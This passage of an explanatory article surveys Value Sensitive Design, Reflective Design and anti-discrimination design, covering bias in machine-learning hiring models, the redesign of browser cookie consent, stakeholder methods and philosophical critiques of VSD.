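# Value Sensitive Design, Reflective Design and Anti-Discrimination Design in AI Systems

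## How values enter software and machine learning

Value Sensitive Design, Reflective Design and anti-discrimination design are approaches to designing technology, particularly software. Their supporters hold that software favours some values over others whether or not its makers intend it, and that designers should therefore address values openly while building it. The approaches developed between the 1990s and the 2010s, mostly through work on websites, office tools and everyday objects. Researchers have since applied them to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases instead of having a programmer write them.

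*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. Privacy and fairness are typical examples.

### Does technology carry values?

A common view is that values do not enter software, because tools are neutral and only the people who use them do good or harm. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, calls this the neutrality thesis and illustrates it with a hammer. Someone can use a hammer to drive nails, flatten dough or kill a person, and no single effect is common to all these uses.

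Brey replies that an effect can belong to an artefact without appearing in every use, as long as it recurs across the central uses, the ones for which people keep making and buying the artefact. A petrol car can serve as a museum piece or a barricade, but people build cars to drive them, and driving burns fuel, makes noise and releases pollutants. In this account, an embedded value is a built-in tendency to promote or harm the realisation of some value. Software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so the harm is embedded in the software. Such a tendency is strong, but someone may take unusual steps to block it.

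An artefact's effects also depend on its surroundings. Brey adapts an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1980 article "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" discussed low bridges in New York. An overpass 180 centimetres high stops taller vehicles wherever it stands. If it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and most black residents travel by bus while most white residents own cars, it keeps most black residents off the island. Wittkower, in *Technology and Discrimination*, accepts that Winner's examples show that artefacts have political effects, but denies that they provide a full theory of discriminatory technology.

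Brey expects built-in consequences to be strongest where an artefact works with little help from a user and stays in one setting. On both counts, a program that sorts job applications in one personnel department is much more like the overpass than the hammer.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, take what they call an interactional position. The features that people design into a technology make some values easier to support and others harder, while its actual use depends on its users' goals. This position rejects both technological determinism, which holds that a technology's properties determine its effects on society, and social determinism, which holds that social forces determine what a technology becomes and that the technology merely passes them on. A screwdriver also works as a poker or a pry bar, but it makes a poor ladle. Similarly, an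 online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold staff accountable but makes privacy difficult.

Users, in turn, influence the software. Staff who dislike the calendar might start entering vague appointment titles, and the developer might respond by adding a setting that hides the details. Friedman and colleagues regard this cycle of use and redesign as normal, with ordinary software updates as the clearest example.

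Brey, who speaks of "embedded" values, and Friedman and colleagues, who deny that values are "inscribed into technology", differ mostly in wording. Brey ties embedded values to typical uses and contexts, which is close to what the interactional view requires. A more serious worry is that the interactional view allows influence in both directions between people and technology, so it will fit almost any history after the fact. It is useful in practice because designers who adopt it must examine both the properties of a system and the people around it, without assuming how much each contributes in a given case.

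### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman, the founder of Value Sensitive Design, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined how bias enters software in their 1996 article "Bias in Computer Systems". *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) uses that article as the starting point for its account of machine learning. Friedman and Nissenbaum count a computer system as biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Both conditions must hold. A random fault that could affect anyone is not systematic, and a lender that rejects people who have repeatedly failed to repay loans is systematic but not obviously unfair.

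They sort bias by its origin:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system, and it usually enters without anyone's intending it. An example is loan software that gives worse recommendations to applicants with ethnic surnames.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing human matters into numbers and categories. A database that matches organ donors with patients may show its results over several screens. If doctors favour the patients on the opening screen, the layout has harmed the rest, though nobody held anything against them.
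- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, when knowledge or social values change or when the real users differ from the ones the designers imagined. A cash machine with long written instructions serves most customers well enough. Install it in a district where many people cannot read, and it shuts them out.

The remedy for a problem depends on its origin. Better data will not fix a problem caused by a screen layout, and testing before release will not reveal a new group of users who arrive three years later.

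### How a supervised model works

Most of the machine learning in disputes about discrimination is supervised learning. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes its parts. The developers choose a target, the outcome they want to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. They collect training examples, which are past cases with known outcomes. Each case also has features, the recorded facts the model uses to predict the outcome, such as income and credit history. During training, an algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into a score and fits the past outcomes well. The formula then gives each new person a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

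In symbols, write X for the features and Y for the target, with Y = 1 if the outcome occurs. The ideal score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the proportion of people with features x for whom the outcome occurs. A real model only approximates this, because no data set holds enough people with every combination of features.

Statistics supplies a formula for the selection threshold, but someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom. A false positive is a person the model flags although the outcome would not occur, and a false negative is a person it misses although the outcome would occur. Suppose a false positive carries a loss of a and a false negative a loss of b. If a person's score r is the probability of the outcome, selecting them has an expected loss of (1 − r)a, and passing them over has an expected loss of rb. Selecting them therefore has the lower expected loss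 when r is greater than a/(a + b). The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.2 if missing a good candidate is four times as bad as interviewing a weak one.

In a hypothetical example of error rates, 1,000 people apply for jobs at a firm that would hire 100 of them if it interviewed everyone. A model selects 150 for interview.

| | Firm would hire | Firm would not hire |
|---|---|---|
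| Model selects | 60 | 90 |
| Model rejects | 40 | 810 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the model wrongly flags, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the model misses, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The model is right about 870 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 87%. A model that flagged nobody would be useless but 90% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when the outcome is rare.

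The two kinds of error can also affect different groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. As Simon and colleagues recount, the dispute was partly about what makes a model fair, and researchers have since proposed many formal definitions.

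### The choices inside a CV-screening model

Hiring models illustrate these decisions well. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used a Fortune 500 company's recruitment records to build models for choosing which applicants should get a first interview. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

The researchers first had to choose a target for the model to predict. No column in a personnel file records who is a good applicant, so they used something the file does contain, which is whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer after an interview. This choice is sensible, but it measures whom this firm hires, so any prejudice among its interviewers enters the model as a fact about the applicant. The researchers had job performance ratings, which might seem a better target, for only a small subset of the workers hired.

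The past cases also reflect the firm's recruiters' choices, years earlier, about whom to interview. The records include outcomes only for the people they interviewed, so if recruiters passed over a certain kind of applicant, the model has few examples from which to learn how such applicants do.

The choice of features can also introduce bias. Reducing a working life to a row of fields loses information, and it may lose more for people with unusual careers, which would be technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. Sensitive attributes are traits, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality, on which unequal treatment may be discrimination. Barocas and colleagues explain that deleting them often fails because many seemingly harmless features correlate slightly with sex, for instance, and a model can combine them to guess it accurately. A single word may also reveal a person's sex. Amazon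 drew wide criticism for a screening tool that marked down CVs containing the term "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

In the hiring study, Li and colleagues compared two rules for the last step, which turns scores into interviews. A standard supervised model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. An exploring model also gives extra credit for uncertainty. If two applicants have the same estimate, it picks the one whose estimate is less certain, because the firm will learn more from that interview.

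| Who selects | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models predicted the same target from the same kind of records, and both selected more women than the recruiters had. But one cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the other more than doubled it. Neither model included a diversity goal. The difference came from a technical decision about uncertainty that many developers would make without thinking of it as a decision about values.

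The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models picked. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews. This method would mislead if recruiters had relied on information missing from the files, but they found no sign of this. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and applicants who got past the strict screeners did no better than those who got past the lenient ones. Still, the comparison used past records from only one company. A firm must also decide whether the standard model's hiring rate, which is five points higher, matters more than a far wider pool of interviewees, and data cannot settle that choice.

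More choices follow once a model is in use. A designer may assume that recruiters will treat the score as one opinion among several, while busy recruiters treat it as final. Simon and colleagues discuss this as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Courts have begun to examine such systems. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco allowed a nationwide collective action against the software company Workday over claims that its screening tools discriminated against applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss was not a final ruling on the merits, lawyers at Duane Morris pointed out.

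Simon and colleagues think that research on fairness in machine learning concentrates too much on pre-existing bias, the prejudice already in the data, and neglects technical and emergent bias. They also think it tends to play down how contestable any formal definition of fairness is and to leave out the institutions around the model. They recommend using Value Sensitive Design more fully to correct these problems. Their paper is a literature review, however, and case studies would be needed to show whether the method improves an actual model.

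### Three approaches to the problem

Friedman and colleagues developed **Value Sensitive Design** (VSD) from the mid-1990s. Its practitioners first consider a system's direct stakeholders, who use or operate it, and its indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. With a CV-screening model, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and an applicant who never sees the tool is an indirect one. Practitioners move back and forth between analysing the values at stake, studying the people, and examining or building the technology. They also consider the designers' own values. *About VSD*, a web page from the approach's research lab, distinguishes these from stakeholders' values and from the values the technology explicitly supports.

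**Reflective Design** dates from 2005, when Phoebe Sengers, Kirsten Boehner, Shay David and Joseph Kaye, all at Cornell University, published the paper that gave it its name. *Reflective Design* acknowledges a debt to VSD but turns first to developers' own assumptions, above all those they share with users. Shared assumptions may go unexamined because no disagreement brings them into the open. For example, a developer and a recruiter can argue about the threshold of a screening model without either asking whether a firm should rank people by score. The paper proposes critical reflection, which means bringing unconscious assumptions to awareness so that people can choose whether to keep them.

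**Anti-discrimination design** starts from the people and communities that a design leaves out. In *Principles of Anti-Discriminatory Design*, Wittkower (2016) argues that good intentions are not enough, because designers' unspoken assumptions about users rarely cover everyone relevant. Designers therefore have to search for disaffordances, Wittkower's term for failures to recognise relevant features of some users. Others who work on discrimination in design focus more on who takes part in the process and who controls the result.

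VSD and Reflective Design are named schools, each with a founding text. VSD's is *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a 1997 book that Friedman edited, and Reflective Design's is the 2005 Cornell paper. Anti-discrimination design is a looser group of approaches that all aim to find and remove discriminatory effects but have no common founder or agreed procedure.

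## Value Sensitive Design and the redesign of web browser cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website asks a browser to store. The browser sends it back on later visits, so the site can recognise the browser. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket. But a web page often contains material from other companies, such as advertisements, and those companies can set cookies too. These third-party cookies let an advertiser recognise one browser across many unrelated sites and build a record of what its user reads.

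In the late 1990s a newly installed browser accepted every cookie and told its user nothing about it. Batya Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues redesigned a browser so that people could give informed consent. The project was an early proof of concept for Value Sensitive Design (VSD), and Friedman and colleagues used it in their 2006 chapter to explain the method's three kinds of investigation:

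- A conceptual investigation works out what a value means and whom a technology affects.
- An empirical investigation studies those people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or any other method of the social sciences.
- A technical investigation examines how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or builds a new design to support it.

Technical investigations study the software itself, while empirical investigations study the people who use it or are affected by it. The two can look alike because both may involve running software and recording what happens.

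### What informed consent requires

A VSD project can start from a value, a technology or a setting, whichever matters most to the designers. The cookie team started from a value. Their conceptual investigation drew on research ethics, particularly the Belmont Report, a set of US principles for protecting people who take part in research. They arrived at five conditions for informed consent online:

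- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms they can reasonably expect.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the person.
- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** the person has a reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

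These conditions are much easier to check in software than the phrase "informed consent" alone. For example, a ten-page notice may satisfy disclosure but fail comprehension. A message with only an OK button fails agreement, even if it includes a good explanation of the risks.

A working definition also shows when two teams use one word for different things. Friedman and two colleagues defined trust as something between people, which exists when others could harm us and we believe they would not. An American report on computer security, *Trust in Cyberspace*, applied the word to systems that perform as expected. A team that follows the report will work on reliability and security, and could finish without asking whether the people behind the system mean its users well.

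### What the browsers allowed

The five conditions then gave the team a standard for judging existing browsers, which was a technical investigation. Millett, Friedman and Felten, in *Cookies and web browser design*, followed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years from 1995. Both had improved. Cookies had become more visible, users had more ways to accept or refuse them, and they could look up what a cookie contained. But Millett and colleagues still identified six problems and suggested remedies. The 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues gives these examples of what was wrong in 1999:

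- The browsers gave users some information about a cookie, but left out the harm or benefit it might bring.
- People who wanted to refuse third-party cookies in Internet Explorer had to decline them one at a time.
- The default setting was the same as in 1995, which was to accept everything.
- Neither browser alerted users when a site wanted to use a cookie, or told them why, as opposed to when it wanted to store one.

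The default is probably the most serious of these problems. Someone who has never heard of cookies has not meaningfully agreed to them, and the menu options added over five years don't help a person who never opens the menu. The last problem, which is easier to miss, is that a person may let a site store a cookie to keep them logged in without knowing what else the site will later do with it.

In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users about it nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Polls only record what people say they want. VSD's empirical investigations are also meant to compare that with what people do, and in this project the comparison changed the design.

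### What the team built, and what users did with it

The team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape Navigator, to add a sidebar beside the web page. Each time a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in the sidebar, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. The user could ignore the entry or click it to open a tool for managing that cookie. The browser also offered information about that cookie, and about cookies in general, when the user might want it.

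While building these features, the team ran formative evaluations, which test unfinished versions to guide the next round of work. The early versions supported informed consent but made the browser harder to use. The team concluded that constant questions undermine consent in two ways. People who must approve many trivial events become numb to the questions and may give an important one no more thought than the rest. And if the interruptions become a nuisance, people stop reading and accept or decline everything automatically.

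So the team added a sixth condition to its definition, minimal distraction, which requires the browser to meet the other five without unduly distracting people from what they are doing. Of everything in the project, this change best illustrates why VSD repeats its investigations. The literature on research ethics had given the team no such condition, perhaps because a volunteer for a medical study signs one form, while a web user might face dozens of requests in an afternoon. The team found the gap only by testing an actual browser, and the revised definition then set a new target for the software.

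The cookie case also complicates the distinction VSD draws between usability and ethical values. VSD illustrates this distinction with an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a system that checks unemployment claims for fraud by asking applicants many personal questions. People might find the system easy to use and still object to it on privacy grounds. With cookies, however, the ethical value depended on usability, because a clumsy consent tool did not produce consent.

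In related research involving Friedman, participants drew what they thought a secure web connection was. One drew encryption protecting information as it crossed the network, and another drew a box around a particular place on the web. These ideas mattered because people relied on them when deciding what to submit online. They also show that the comprehension condition is hard to meet, since two people can read the same message about security and picture different protections.

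The team built working software and released it as a Mozilla plug-in, so the project shows that designers can turn a moral idea into browser features. The project is weaker evidence that VSD was necessary, because a good usability team might have found the distraction problem without the philosophy, though it might not have treated a quick, thoughtless "yes" as a failure.

### From a value to a design requirement

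Getting from "people should give informed consent" to a red entry in a sidebar takes several steps. "Translating Values into Design Requirements" (2013), by the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, proposes a way to set them out, called a values hierarchy. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms stating what the design should achieve or avoid in the middle, and design requirements specific enough for an engineer to build and test at the bottom. In one of van de Poel's examples, chicken farming, the value of animal welfare leads to a norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area for each hen.

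The cookie project came a decade earlier, but its results fit the scheme:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | People should know a cookie's likely benefits and harms | Clicking on a cookie's entry gives access to an explanation |
| Informed consent | People should be able to refuse a cookie or change their minds | The user can manage that cookie from the same place |
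| Informed consent | Requests should not pull people away from their task | New cookies appear in a sidebar and do not interrupt the page |

Each step from left to right makes the previous one more specific, and each item exists for the sake of the one to its left. An engineer who wonders why the sidebar exists can trace it back to consent. If nobody can trace a requirement back to any value, the team can ask whether it needs that requirement.

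No step in the hierarchy follows strictly from the one before it. "Requests should not pull people away from their task" would also support a browser that silently blocks all third-party cookies. That would avoid distraction but take the decision away from the user, so someone has to judge whether it still respects consent. The advantage of the hierarchy is that critics can say exactly which step they reject. An advertiser may accept the value and the norm but dispute the red colouring, arguing that it makes every third-party cookie look dangerous.

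The hierarchy does not settle what to do when norms compete. For example, explaining each cookie more fully improves disclosure but also distracts the user more. In VSD, this is a value tension, where supporting one value, or one group's values, undermines another. Under VSD, designers should treat most tensions as limits on the range of workable designs and look for a design that respects both sides. The sidebar is a reasonable example because it offers more information but lets users decide when to look at it.

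### Who counts as a stakeholder

The cookie project focused on the person using the browser, a direct stakeholder. Other people may also have an interest. For instance, a browser's list of stored cookies can show one member of a household which sites another has visited.

Indirect stakeholders play a much larger part in another early VSD project, in which researchers put large screens in windowless offices and showed live video of the plaza outside. The researchers had reason to expect a benefit, because an earlier hospital study had found that patients recovered better from surgery with a view of trees than with a view of a brick wall. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, who appeared on the screens but did not use them, were the indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues write in their 2017 survey of VSD methods that the displays might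 be good for the office workers but could intrude on the privacy and security of the passers-by, especially women. If the team had tested only whether the office workers liked the screens, it would have had no reason to consider the effects on passers-by.

Designers often overlook indirect stakeholders, even when those stakeholders are the reason a system exists. Computerised medical records are the standard example in VSD. Their designers often attended to insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little attention to patients' privacy.

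A stakeholder analysis describes roles, and one person can have several. A city planner who uses a traffic simulation at work is a direct stakeholder, and is also an indirect one if the new road will run past their house. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders does not depend on rank. A worker on an assembly line may use a system all day and have no say in it. Designers therefore have to give such people ways to object without risking their jobs. For children and others who may be unable to speak for themselves in the process, designers should find representatives from the group or, if that is not possible, advocates.

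Deciding which indirect stakeholders to include is hard because some technologies indirectly affect almost everyone. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many groups as possible, then prioritizing those the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should be able to defend each inclusion with an argument or evidence, and should explain why they left other groups out.

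In the plaza, a team might reasonably include people who cross it every day and leave out a tourist who passes through once. It would be harder to defend leaving out daily passers-by on the grounds that they are difficult to recruit for interviews, since that difficulty reflects the team's budget and has no bearing on how much the cameras affect them. But the rule of thumb gives no way to compare a severe effect on ten people with a mild one on ten thousand. The survey lists choosing which indirect stakeholders to set aside, and justifying that choice, among the areas that most need new methods. According to *About VSD*, the researchers have since developed stakeholder tokens, a kit for laying out the groups around a system and how they relate, which has a category for excluded stakeholders.

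After identifying the groups, designers list the likely benefits and harms for each and match these to values. Sometimes the match is obvious, as between an invasion of privacy and the value of privacy. It is less straightforward for a companion robot, which may comfort someone, a matter of psychological welfare, but also raises questions about accountability and identity.

### Whose values go into the design

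Designers' own values can enter a project without anyone agreeing to them, so VSD distinguishes between designer, project and stakeholder values. Designer values are the personal and professional values of the people doing the work. Project values are those the project is openly committed to supporting, often through a public process or as a condition of its funding. Stakeholder values are those of the people who use the system or are affected by it, and different groups often disagree.

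The distinction mattered in practice in UrbanSim, a large simulation that helps planners and the public compare policies on land use and transport. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but one of the project's values was representativeness, which meant treating environmental concerns and others, such as economic development, even-handedly. A simulation with ten measures of pollution and one of business growth would not have been representative, even if all eleven were accurate. The team scheduled regular design reviews to check that its own preferences were not dominating the design.

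Those reviews depend on designers noticing their own leanings. Friedman and colleagues also recommend that researchers describe their backgrounds in print. One team that worked with video interviews from the UN tribunal for Rwanda described its members' professions, their experience in the region and their independence from the Rwandan government. Readers can then judge whose perspective might be missing.

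### Scenarios and cards

Interviews work well for technologies that people already know, but it is harder to ask about one that nobody has built. For these, VSD practitioners write value scenarios, which are short stories about life with a future system. Designers have long used stories to show how someone would carry out a task with a product. Value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders, widespread adoption, and the technology's effects over time.

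Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 scenarios for a 2010 study of phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a widowed father named Paul has a close relationship with his 14-year-old son, Ben. A colleague boasts to Paul that her husband secretly installed an app called PhoneTracker on their daughter's phone, and says parents who don't use such a tool are negligent. Paul gives in and follows Ben's life for months. He finds nothing wrong, but he also learns things about Ben's best friend, Jon, that Jon's parents probably do not know. Then Ben catches Paul looking at the app's website, and their relationship never quite recovers.

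An ordinary product scenario could have ended with Paul reassured. This one continues, and so includes two groups of indirect stakeholders, the friend and the friend's parents. It also suggests that widespread use could make parents who trust their children look careless. The story is fiction, and researchers who worry about surveillance will tend to write stories in which surveillance goes badly. The story can suggest a harm to investigate, but it provides little evidence of how likely that harm is.

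One remedy is to have stakeholders write the stories. Jill Woelfer and colleagues (2011) asked homeless young people, and the service providers and police officers who dealt with them, how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. One young man would have used a phone to record police harassment. A young woman thought a hitchhiker would put off dangerous drivers by holding a phone to her ear, even if it didn't work. Another young man doubted that phones help at all, because if you report a crime "you might get beat up later for snitching". In a later study, people who had built paper or clay models of a safer phone received 11 of these stories. Each participant chose a story and either changed the model to deal with it or explained why no change was necessary.

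The Envisioning Cards offer similar prompts for teams with little time. The set has 32 cards, organised around stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology spreads widely). Each card has a title and picture on one side and a theme and short activity on the other. Titles include "Reappropriation", about people using a product for something its makers did not intend, and "Political Realities". According to *About VSD*, designers have used the cards in work on phones for homeless young people in the United States and on national health care systems in East Africa. The cards are only prompts, so a team can complete the activity on indirect stakeholders without meeting any.

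The survey's remaining methods include drawing exercises, interviews about what people find acceptable and why, manuals for classifying their answers, prototypes, and long-term fieldwork.

### Value dams and flows

All these methods produce more concerns than a team can satisfy, so it has to choose which to address. Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman and two colleagues developed a way to do this in "Value Tensions in Design" (2007), a study of groupware (software for working together) at a large software company. The system let employees share code and answer each other's questions. The tensions concerned privacy, reputation and awareness of what colleagues were doing. An employee can gain a reputation by giving good answers in public, but can lose it by asking a silly question.

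The method sorts possible features by how people react to them. A value dam is an option that some stakeholders, even a few, strongly oppose, so the designers remove it. A value flow is an option that a large share of stakeholders want, which the designers prioritize. Miller and colleagues applied the method to company policy as well as software. The technical options included anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution, and the policy options concerned whether managers would reward contributors in annual performance reviews.

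Suppose another firm asks 100 employees about five options for such a system. The numbers are invented. The last three columns show the results under different thresholds for dams and flows.

| Option | Strongly oppose | Want | Dam 10%, flow 50% | Dam 7%, flow 50% | Dam 10%, flow 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the asker's name on every question | 22% | 41% | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Allow anonymous questions | 4% | 68% | Prioritise | Prioritise | Prioritise |
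| Show how often colleagues reuse a person's code | 8% | 63% | Prioritise | Remove | Prioritise |
| Count contributions in annual reviews | 9% | 52% | Prioritise | Remove | Leave open |
| Send a weekly digest | 2% | 35% | Leave open | Leave open | Leave open |

Lowering the dam threshold from 10% to 7% eliminates two of the three popular options, even though no employee has changed their mind. Both thresholds are within the range of about 7–10% that VSD researchers have used. Friedman and colleagues describe this range as a heuristic and the right threshold as an open research question. The threshold is even cruder in a small survey. With 20 respondents and a threshold of 10%, it takes only two strong objectors to remove a feature.

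The result also depends on how the designers group the answers, which is a question of stakeholder analysis. If the nine employees who strongly oppose counting contributions in reviews all come from a group of 30 junior staff, they make up 9% of the workforce but 30% of the juniors. A designer who looks at each group separately would remove the option under either dam threshold, but one who pools the answers might make it a priority.

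A practical reason to give a few people a veto is that strong opposition from a minority can stop a workplace from adopting a tool. The moral case is less clear because the method counts strong objections without judging them, so a few managers who want to know who asks naive questions could block anonymity for everyone else. It also misses the objections of people the designers never asked. The method works best as a warning that an option needs more discussion, particularly when the figures are close to a threshold.

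Other teams have used value dams where the stakes are higher. Tamara Denning and colleagues (2010) showed heart patients rough models of ways to secure the wireless connection to an implanted device, including a bracelet with a printed password and a tattoo that encoded the password in ink that was either ordinary or visible only under ultraviolet light. They used value dams to rule out approaches that patients found objectionable. In the study of phone-monitoring apps, researchers used the same method to identify conditions under which an app should not collect certain data about teenagers.

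One comparison suggests that considering such tensions early can help. In 2009, Janet Davis, a former student of the VSD founders, compared Miller's system with BlueReach, another tool for sharing knowledge at work. BlueReach's designers had thought of reputation as a reward for contributing, and learned only after a disappointing launch that people also feared for their reputations. Miller's team had asked about this before building anything, and its launch appears to have gone well. But the two systems must have differed in many other ways, so VSD may not deserve all the credit.

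### Should designers start from a list of values?

In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues list 13 values that computer systems often affect. Nine come largely from moral theories about duties, rights and consequences: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (making everyone a successful user), trust, autonomy, informed consent, and accountability. The other four are courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. They present the list as an aid to thought and say that it is incomplete. They also warn that the values overlap, as privacy and informed consent did in the cookie project.

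In "Values as Lived Experience" (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argue that an earlier version of the list favours the values that researchers in human-computer interaction already study over those of the people a design will affect. Designers who arrive with 12 headings may sort whatever they hear under them and miss anything that does not fit. Le Dantec and colleagues would start with the people instead. They recommend photo elicitation, in which participants' photographs guide the interview, because it gives participants more control over the topic.

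The list also raised suspicion because VSD's founders claim that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. They give the example of Inuit living in an igloo, who protect privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. They present universality as an empirical finding about some values and accept that others belong to particular cultures. But a critic may fairly ask who decides which values are universal, because the printed list appears to have settled this already.

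In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) took up this criticism from within VSD, since Alan Borning had helped to establish the VSD laboratory. They thought that VSD "overclaims" in several respects and that this discouraged people from adopting it. They wanted it to moderate its position on universal values, and they asked researchers to give more room to participants' voices and make their own clearer. They would keep the lists but put them in context, so that readers know that mostly well-off Western academics drew them up. They also saw a risk that, without a list, designers with little time for fieldwork may overlook a problem that earlier projects had found.

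Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, concede that any list may privilege some values, and the groups who see themselves in it, and that stakeholders could draw up their own. They also admit that the 2003 version of the list was badly worded where it described its values as having "a distinct claim on resources in the design process", which sounds like a ranking. The intended point was that human values in general deserve time and money, which few software projects gave them at the time. But they still defend having a list, because without one each team must identify and define values from scratch and has less to point to when a manager asks why privacy belongs in the budget. They expect practice, more than further argument, to resolve the tension.

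The projects in this section give each side some support. The cookie team chose informed consent before testing anything with users, and the Harris poll suggests this was a good choice. But minimal distraction, the condition that most changed the design, came from the tests. The researchers who worked with homeless young people also chose safety in advance, and a participant pointed out that calling the police could make someone less safe. In both cases, the starting value guided the research, and people's experience corrected the researchers' idea of what that value required. Neither case can show what the researchers missed by starting with a fixed value, which is Le Dantec and colleagues' main concern. A team could test for this with little extra work by holding its first interviews before anyone looks at the list of values, then comparing the findings with the list.

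## The missing ethical theory and the IEEE 7000 standard

Le Dantec and colleagues worried that VSD's printed list of values settles too much in advance. Some philosophers have nearly the opposite complaint, that VSD settles too little. In "What Values in Design?" (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that it gives designers no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, developed the criticism, which runs roughly as follows:

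1. VSD finds out what people value.
2. The fact that people value something does not show that designers ought to promote it.
3. Only an ethical theory can supply the missing "ought".
4. So without an ethical theory, VSD cannot say which values count or how to settle a conflict between them.

Suppose a city asks residents whether its website should publish the names of everyone who claims housing benefit, and 80% say yes. A designer who refuses needs a reason beyond the survey results. A value dam would block the feature only if enough of the respondents were claimants who objected strongly.

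### Does the argument work?

A conceptual investigation can bring in moral claims from sources other than users, so the claim that VSD merely finds out what people value is only partly true. The cookie team, for example, took its starting conditions for informed consent from research ethics rather than from a poll of users. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes a related approach in which designers check whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable as well as socially accepted.

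But VSD gives designers no method for making that check. Its definition of a value emphasises ethics and morality but includes no test for what qualifies. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some writers have counted morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. The paper suggests that moral values are the ones that override others. This is little help to a design team, which would need to know which value should override the others before it could tell which one was moral.

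The fact that people value something does not establish that designers should promote it. Jacobs and Huldtgren call this mistaken inference the naturalistic fallacy, though the point about "is" and "ought" goes back to David Hume. They think VSD is especially vulnerable to this criticism because its founders claimed that some values are universal. Even if every culture valued privacy, it would not follow that designers should promote it. The founders have since softened their position. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Friedman and Hendry now offer no "definitive answer" on universality.

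However, bridging the gap requires much less than a complete ethical theory. "Designers should give weight to what matters to the people a system affects" is a moral claim, and combined with a survey it yields conclusions about what designers should do. VSD's call for designers to consider indirect stakeholders already relies on a similar claim. But the claim is too weak for the housing benefit case because it doesn't specify when to overrule a majority.

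The weakest step is assuming that an ethical theory would do better. Jacobs and Huldtgren consider three kinds of theory. Grand principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian instruction to maximise welfare, are often too abstract to determine a single design. Reasoning from settled cases requires a principle for deciding which similarities matter. They prefer mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept these while disagreeing about their foundations. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. A team then specifies the principle by spelling out who must do what, when and how.

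They acknowledge that people specify and balance the same principles differently, and that it is unclear how to justify a choice when two principles conflict. They found a similar difficulty in VSD. They also leave the choice of theory to the practitioners, so two teams could pick different theories, reach different designs and still need a reason to prefer one theory to the other. In *Values and Pragmatic Action*, Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009) had listed justifying a values framework among the main challenges in two attempts to bring ethics into technical design teams.

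Ranking values may not address what people disagree about. Dignum, Correljé and colleagues (2015), in *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, studied the Dutch argument over shale gas and found that supporters and opponents seemed to endorse the same values but disagreed about what each value required in practice. A theory that placed safety above prosperity would not have settled how safe a well has to be.

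A narrower objection still holds. A VSD team that overrules some stakeholders, or sides with some against others, relies on a moral premise and should state and defend it. It may not need a whole ethical theory to do so.

### Starting from a theory or from human rights

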